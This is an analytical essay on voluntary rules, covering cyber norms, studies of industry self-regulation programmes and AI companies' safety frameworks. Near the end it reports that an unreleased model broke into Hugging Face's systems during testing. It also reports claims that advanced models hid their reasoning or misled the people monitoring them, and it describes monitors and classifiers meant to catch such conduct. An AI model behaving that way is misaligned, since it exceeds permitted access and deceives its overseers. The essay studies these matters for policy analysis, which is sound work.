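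The improvement was partial and probably temporary. In 2018 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center found that Chinese activity continued, though "at lower volumes" than before the pledge, mostly against defence contractors and technology firms. That December, Britain and the United States accused hackers acting for China of widespread theft of trade secrets (Channel 4 News, *Britain accuses China of cyber-espionage*, 2018). New Zealand's government linked the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security (New Zealand NCSC, 2018). The trade war between Washington and Beijing had begun that year, and China had less to gain from good relations. If China had come to accept the pledge as a norm it ought to follow, its compliance should have depended less on those relations.

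### Power grids and hospitals

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report, which contained eleven norms. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They struck the grid again a year later. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies, ports and hospitals in many countries. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over all three operations. Russia, whose expert had joined the 2015 consensus, denied responsibility.

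These attacks came while Russia was already fighting Ukraine, so a voluntary norm had little chance of stopping them. Russia also faced few immediate consequences. Britain and the United States publicly blamed it for NotPetya eight months after the attack, and charges over the first blackout came after nearly five years. China, by contrast, faced charges and a threat of sanctions before it gave its pledge. States seldom cause blackouts in peacetime, but this was also true before 2015, so their restraint is weak evidence that the norm has an effect.

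Influence operations were another gap in the norms. In 2016 Russian hackers stole and leaked emails from American political organisations. Fidler's *The U.S. Election Hacks, Cybersecurity, and International Law* treats the episode as a setback for Obama's use of norms as "rules of the road". Stealing the emails was spying, which the United States had wanted to leave unregulated, and none of the eleven norms mentions elections. The United States did not class election systems as critical infrastructure until January 2017, and even then the category did not cover a party's emails.

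Criminals have done much of the later damage to hospitals. In 2021 a gang that probably operated from Russia locked computers at Ireland's health service, forcing it to shut down its systems nationwide. Under the third norm, states should not knowingly tolerate such gangs, but a government can say it did not know. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that Ireland cited this attack at the July 2026 meeting and that Tonga cited one from 2023.

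In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid as a warning. President Trump denied the report. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American energy, water and transport networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The sixth norm forbids damaging infrastructure or impairing its service, so intruders who only wait inside a power company's network have not clearly broken it.

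## Statistical studies of standard-setting and voluntary industry programmes

Nobody can say how much Chinese hacking would have fallen without the Obama-Xi pledge, because there was only one pledge and several other things changed at the same time. Researchers who study industry, however, can compare thousands of firms. Some have studied which firms get the rules they want when committees write international standards, and others whether firms that join voluntary programmes do less harm than firms that stay out.

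### Who gets to write a product standard

Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish about 80 per cent of international product standards, which might fix the dimensions of a freight container or the design of a gas stove. Compliance is voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization must base regulations that affect imports on international standards whenever possible, so a standards committee's choice often ends up in law.

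Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, started from the battle of the sexes game, in which all firms want a common standard but disagree about which one. They argued that a firm's chance of being the first mover depends largely on how its home country happens to organise standard-setting. Most European countries have a single national standards body, which passes news of international projects to its members and combines their views into one position. In the United States, several hundred competing organisations write standards, and each shares what it knows about international projects only with its own members.

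These differences matter because of ISO's procedure. A committee settles the scope of a standard first and the details later, and it does not return to an earlier stage unless members reject the whole draft, so a firm that hears about a project late can argue only about what is still undecided. Committees also try to accommodate any country that objects on technical grounds, but a country's objection carries little weight if its own firms contradict one another.

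In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices, in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32 per cent (Büthe and Mattli, 2010, *Standards for global markets*).

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be set internationally | 87% | 95% |
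| Think standards should be set internationally first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| Usually hear of a new project at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Usually hear of it while they can still change it | under 70% | 83% |
| Call early involvement important to their influence | 73% | 79% |

European firms were also more active. Among firms with similar exports, switching costs and committee experience, a European firm was about 11 percentage points less likely than an American one to be involved rarely or never. The first drafts of new standards were closer to what European firms already did. Few firms on either side asked their governments for help.

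Being first to market is different from being early in a standards committee. A company that launches a popular product early can make its design a de facto standard by gaining users, as in Arthur's adoption model and as Microsoft did with Windows. In an ISO committee, a firm with decades of sales can still be a latecomer if it learns of a project after the committee has settled the scope. It then has to redesign a successful product to match a competitor's.

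Krasner's emphasis on power does not explain the results well, because the United States and Europe are about equally strong in trade negotiations. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, Büthe and Mattli summarise surveys of more than two thousand firms. They report that American interests usually prevail in international accounting rules because American institutions, unlike European ones, spread information and combine views well in finance. The two regions therefore swap places when the institutions differ.

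Voting rules may also contribute. Each country has one vote in ISO's final ballot, so Europe has dozens and the United States has one, whereas members of the accounting board vote as individuals. But voting rules cannot explain why American firms hear about projects later. A more serious weakness is that the surveys relied on managers' own reports of their influence, and managers may get involved mainly where they expect to win.

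Firms that control a standard can also use safety as a pretext for excluding competitors. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a design standard for skis at the request of the country's young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer met the standard, and the official reason for it was that Japanese snow was different. Japan withdrew the standard after American and European governments complained, but by then the ski season was effectively over.

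### The problem of who joins

A simple comparison of members' and non-members' pollution can make a voluntary programme look more effective than it is, because the firms that join may have been cleaner already. It can also make a useful programme look harmful if dirty firms join to improve their image. The main studies differ mostly in how they deal with this self-selection.

A second difficulty follows from the pre-emption model, in which an industry restrains itself to prevent a law. The law would bind every firm, so firms outside the programme may cut pollution as well. A comparison of members with non-members would then understate the benefit.

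### Responsible Care

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Firms had to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

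King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took emissions data from a public register to which American factories must report, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type.

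Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, about a tenth of the normal spread in firms' yearly improvement. Measured by total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it.

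King and Lenox dealt with self-selection by also comparing each firm with its own record in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between members and non-members. The estimated effect of membership stayed negative but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This method uses only firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

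*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that affected whether a company joined the programme but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. One such factor was the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

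On this measure, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain. The method assumes that cleaner techniques do not spread between a company's plants. In an earlier draft, the same economists found no difference on average, and found a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution per employee only under some assumptions. None of the versions shows an average improvement among members.

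The same two economists found in separate work that Responsible Care reduced accidents. This makes sense if the programme was meant to protect the industry's reputation, because explosions make the news and routine emissions seldom do. King and Lenox contrasted pollution with overfishing, which directly hurts everyone who fishes. Pollution hurts chemical firms only through public opinion, which a trade association can try to change without reducing pollution.

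### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. The EPA promised companies that it would not inspect them less if they joined or give them special scrutiny if they refused (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008).

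Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants and non-participants in the chemical industry. To account for self-selection, they first estimated what made a firm likely to join and then adjusted the comparison of releases for it. Firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future liabilities and compliance costs. Participants cut their releases significantly more than non-participants between 1991 and 1993. Joining reduced firms' current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of long-run profit.

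Later researchers disagreed about whether the programme had caused the cuts. Companies had begun reducing these chemicals before the programme started in 1991, but reductions were counted from 1988, so it was credited with three years in which it did not exist. Innes and Sam describe a 2007 reanalysis by Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not Madhu Khanna, who wrote the 1999 study), in which the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also found little sign that the programme had worked when they looked at individual facilities. But Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that it had. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say both sides argue with equal conviction.

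### ISO 14001

ISO published its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. To obtain a certificate, a factory must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan for correcting problems. Certification usually involves an outside auditor, who returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. The standard requires a factory to commit to polluting less and obeying the law more often, but does not require it to do either.

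Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. Like Khanna and Damon, they modelled the decision to join and used the result to adjust the comparison. They also accounted for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996.

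Certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year. The effect was slightly smaller among facilities with a perfect earlier record. However, the article reports that certified facilities were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about one point, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. One of these assumes that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by making it more or less likely to join. That is doubtful, since heavy polluters may also attract more attention from inspectors.

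In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 facilities and found that those certified to the ISO 14001 environmental management standard cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which uses data on thousands of American factories, finds that the standard attracted cleaner companies, which improved further after adopting it.

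### What the better programmes had in common

Outside audits are the most obvious difference between ISO 14001 and early Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash thought that audits deterred firms from joining and then doing nothing, and the regulators and managers they interviewed largely agreed. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) pooled earlier studies and found that participants on average improved no more than non-participants, and that programmes in which firms monitored themselves did worst.

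From 2005, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme required every member to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no detectable effect on emissions. This is better evidence about audits than the ISO studies, because reluctant members had to be audited too. Factories choose whether to seek ISO certification, so their willingness to be audited may account for some of the improvement in those studies.

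The rule being checked also limits what an audit can achieve. If a code requires a plan to reduce waste, a firm can pass with a plan that achieves very little.

Sanctions are harder to study because few voluntary programmes have used them. King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run to inspect one another's plants. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But there is no comparison group of nuclear plants outside the institute. The industry also had few companies and little price competition, which made cooperation easier.

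Government enforcement also seems to matter for ISO 14001. Facilities that had received more inspections and facilities in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollution were more likely to seek a certificate. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), Potoski and Prakash found that the standard's effect on pollution varies with the strictness of a country's own regulations. They did not claim that the standard would still work if the law were weaker.

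In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and have some way of revising their rules as they grow. The evidence for this is limited because the samples contain thousands of plants but cover only a handful of programmes, which differ in many ways at once. King and Lenox noted this limitation in their own study, which they called a single case.

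Programmes outside heavy industry have a similarly mixed record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviews schemes that certify goods and services as environmentally friendly. It identifies 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

Researchers could test the chemical industry's promises only because American law already required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the industry's voluntary programme. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. They proposed leaving enforcement to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, who can investigate individual firms and have no stake in the result. AI companies' safety pledges are harder to test statistically,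 because there is no public register of how often their systems cause harm.

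## What AI companies' safety frameworks promise and whether the promises are kept

Without a public register of harm, anyone checking an AI company's safety framework has to rely on the framework's text, the company's reports on its models, and occasional incidents or leaks.

### How the format spread

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. None of the commitments set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

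Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to write similar documents. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), each company would assess its models' risks, define thresholds at which a risk became unacceptable unless mitigated, and publish its framework before a summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and 17 Chinese developers made similar promises at the end of 2024.

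Meta published its framework a week before the Paris deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The twelve companies on METR's 2025 list had all signed the Seoul commitments, but the other eight signatories, including Mistral, IBM and Samsung, were not on the list.

Anthropic counts the spread of such policies among the successes of its own, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the companies that adopted them later were working to a deadline that governments had set. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's example persuaded them.

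### What the companies copied

In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. The leading companies also watch for much the same dangers, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

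The companies set different thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's lower biological threshold, which it calls High, if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so one that only matched what people could do with other tools would not qualify. Two companies could therefore test the same model, reach different conclusions and both be following their own rules.

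Pistillo groups the early criticisms of the frameworks into three complaints: vague thresholds, a narrow range of risks, and too little detail for outsiders to verify anything. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, later graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so companies had copied the outline of the format but left out many of its better parts. The scores depend on the researchers' view of good practice and don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

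In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to the format itself because it lets the developer decide which risks are tolerable. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta judges what is acceptable. The international guide to writing safety standards instead defines a tolerable risk as one that is acceptable by society's current values. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can still lower real risk.

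### One threshold and its safeguards

The threshold with the longest record in practice concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic then applies a set of protections it calls ASL-3:

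- **Classifiers.** Separate AI systems check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. They must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed for this purpose.
- **Controlled exemptions.** Trusted users can work without the classifiers, and access controls keep everyone else out of this arrangement.
- **Searches for jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's own testers look for jailbreaks, the company pays outsiders who find them, and it gathers intelligence on people trying to misuse its models.
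- **Security.** Anthropic protects the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers.

The policy also recommends a standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that neither the use of its products nor the theft of its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

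Anthropic has found it harder to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. In May 2025 the company applied the protections as a precaution, and it reports that the cost was reasonable.

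Anthropic developed better classifiers to comply with its own rule, which is the best evidence that a framework has changed what a company does. The classifiers mainly benefit people who will never use Anthropic's products. The evidence comes from Anthropic, but users can see for themselves that the classifiers exist.

The next threshold, for novel weapons, covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute, but the company itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, along with advice to policymakers. Its own document therefore shows that it has promised less than it thinks the danger requires.

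### The promise to pause

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

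The February 2026 rewrite removed that promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also expected some of the strictest safeguards to be impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

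Narrower promises replaced the old ones. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
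| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

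The table leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic most, a close race against careless rivals. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and the July version commits it to "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In the river example, factories kept to a limit only if they could see one another's discharges, and AI developers can see much less of one another's safeguards.

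The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred an open retreat to a silent breach later. The change weakened the policy because Anthropic may now do something it had promised not to do, and its reason is what rivals might do, not new evidence that its models are safer. Anthropic could still be right that a pause by one company would reduce the danger very little. But it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and so could any other company in the race.

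Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases, without comparable safeguards, a model at either of OpenAI's two capability levels, High or Critical. Before lowering them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

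The requirement to announce a change is valuable because outsiders would at least know about it. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the more dangerous a rival's release is, the less OpenAI would add to the total risk by weakening its own safeguards. The final condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the competitor that prompted the change, so if that competitor had almost none, the minimum would be very low.

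Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's "uniquely enable" test had a similar effect from the start, because a dangerous ability could stop being unique once a rival released a model that had it. All four companies have thus made some of their commitments depend on what their competitors do.

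### Corrections and retreats

A company can have good reason to relax its safety rules. A rule written in 2023 about models that did not yet exist was bound to contain mistakes, and a company that could never amend it would waste effort on the wrong dangers. The table lists some of the smaller revisions.

| Date | Company | Revision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months instead of three | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
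| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own prompts further tests, not automatic safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion leaves the framework | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse through jailbreaks is likelier |
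| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Models might change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to check the company, can demand outside review of risk reports | To formalise the trust's oversight |

Within six months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about much the same danger, persuasion by AI. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said it would handle persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. That position is coherent, but OpenAI wrote the definition itself, and a narrower definition reduces the number of tests it has to run.

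Anthropic's relaxed standard on insiders took effect eight days before the company first activated ASL-3. The reasoning for the change is plausible for a threat that involves many users. However, because Anthropic was about to have to meet the original standard, it is especially hard to tell whether the company relaxed it because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its safety policy during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design one set of tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Few companies in any industry publish such a list, but in three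 of the four cases Anthropic's remedy included changing the rule.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it, leaving the overall rate of progress constant.

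There is a reasonable case for refining the definition, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. But each refinement also moves the point at which other duties begin. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models above this threshold. It must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers such a model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

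### The first model at OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test in August 2026. Under the 2025 text, a model has Critical cyber capability if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. The company had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

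On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Separately, another unreleased model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

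Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also introduced detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity that triggered it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

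These were expensive steps, and the framework was one reason for them. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that bases precautions on measured ability will fail in this way whenever the measurement is too low.

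It is also hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls, while many other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and that it was specifying the safeguards as it went. An outsider could not judge this without knowing which runs continued and under what standards. The promised update was late. On 18 August, the company was still rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

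OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, stricter isolation of the model during development and encryption of saved copies. In the same period, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

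### Scores, late reports and what outsiders cannot see

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, is the most systematic check on the earlier promises. It grades 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

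A zero on that scale means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without describing how, so the study is a better measure of openness than of security. It does show that most signatories had given the public no way to check one of their central promises.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In its first index, in December 2024, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C, and Meta received an F. A year later the best grade was C+. The institute has called for a pause in AI development, and its experts rely partly on judgement, so the ranking of companies is more informative than the letter grades.

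Missing or late safety reports are easier to verify. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that the early release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report about six weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

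Outsiders can count frameworks, compare their wording and note when a report is late, but in February 2026 they still had no standard audit of what happens inside the companies. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy and says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

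Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer will examine whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. Such a review may not achieve much, since compulsory certification of the chemical industry's management codes had no detectable effect on emissions.

### Staff concerns about unreleased models

Some of the evidence from inside the companies is more worrying than their published reports. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the unreleased models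 safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. If so, part of the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August is less reliable, because its automated investigators examine whatever reasoning is available. The detectors that read internal activity do not depend on the model's account.

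OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The company had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees share their view, but the companies did not deny that their strongest models were hard to control.

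Keeping the models in-house, which some employees favour, would avoid many of the checks that come with a public release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it itself decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy give final approval to its regular risk reports. Since July 2026 the company has had to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before, a change it explained by the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth.

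## How company safety frameworks are entering law

Before 2025, an AI company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of a law based on those frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar format. So far, though, these laws mostly require companies to keep the commitments they choose to make.

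### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A legislature can write the norm into a statute, as California did with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient to protect the public. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

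A regulator can also adopt the norm in a code. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep their systems secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine American and international texts, explains that EU legislators left the details to a Code of Practice because the technology was so new. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Most leading companies signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show the regulator in some other way that it complies with the Act.

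Safety frameworks could also enter law through the courts, though more slowly. In a negligence case, other companies' practice is evidence but does not decide whether a company was negligent. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few operators supplied them. On that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for leaving out a safeguard that its competitors had published, or even one that nobody had adopted. There is no sign yet of courts applying this reasoning to safety frameworks. Wiener's office pointed out that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, and Yu and Hutson's search of federal court opinions found no litigation over safety and certification.

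Customers can write a framework's terms into their contracts. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects businesses that buy AI to add developers' transparency reports, audit summaries and incident disclosures to their checks on suppliers. It also expects restrictions on how customers use a model to become standard in such contracts. Insurers could also push developers to adopt frameworks by charging more, or refusing cover, where a developer has none. American fire insurers did something like this from the 1890s by paying for the product tests that led to the Underwriters Laboratories mark. For frontier AI, both routes are still mostly predictions, and only statutes and the EU code are clearly in use.

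### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Almost all of these texts require developers to set and publish their own risk thresholds. Anthropic's September 2023 policy defined its ASL-3 level partly by whether a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people could do without a language model. Anthropic chose the definition, the tests and the resulting safeguards. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds.

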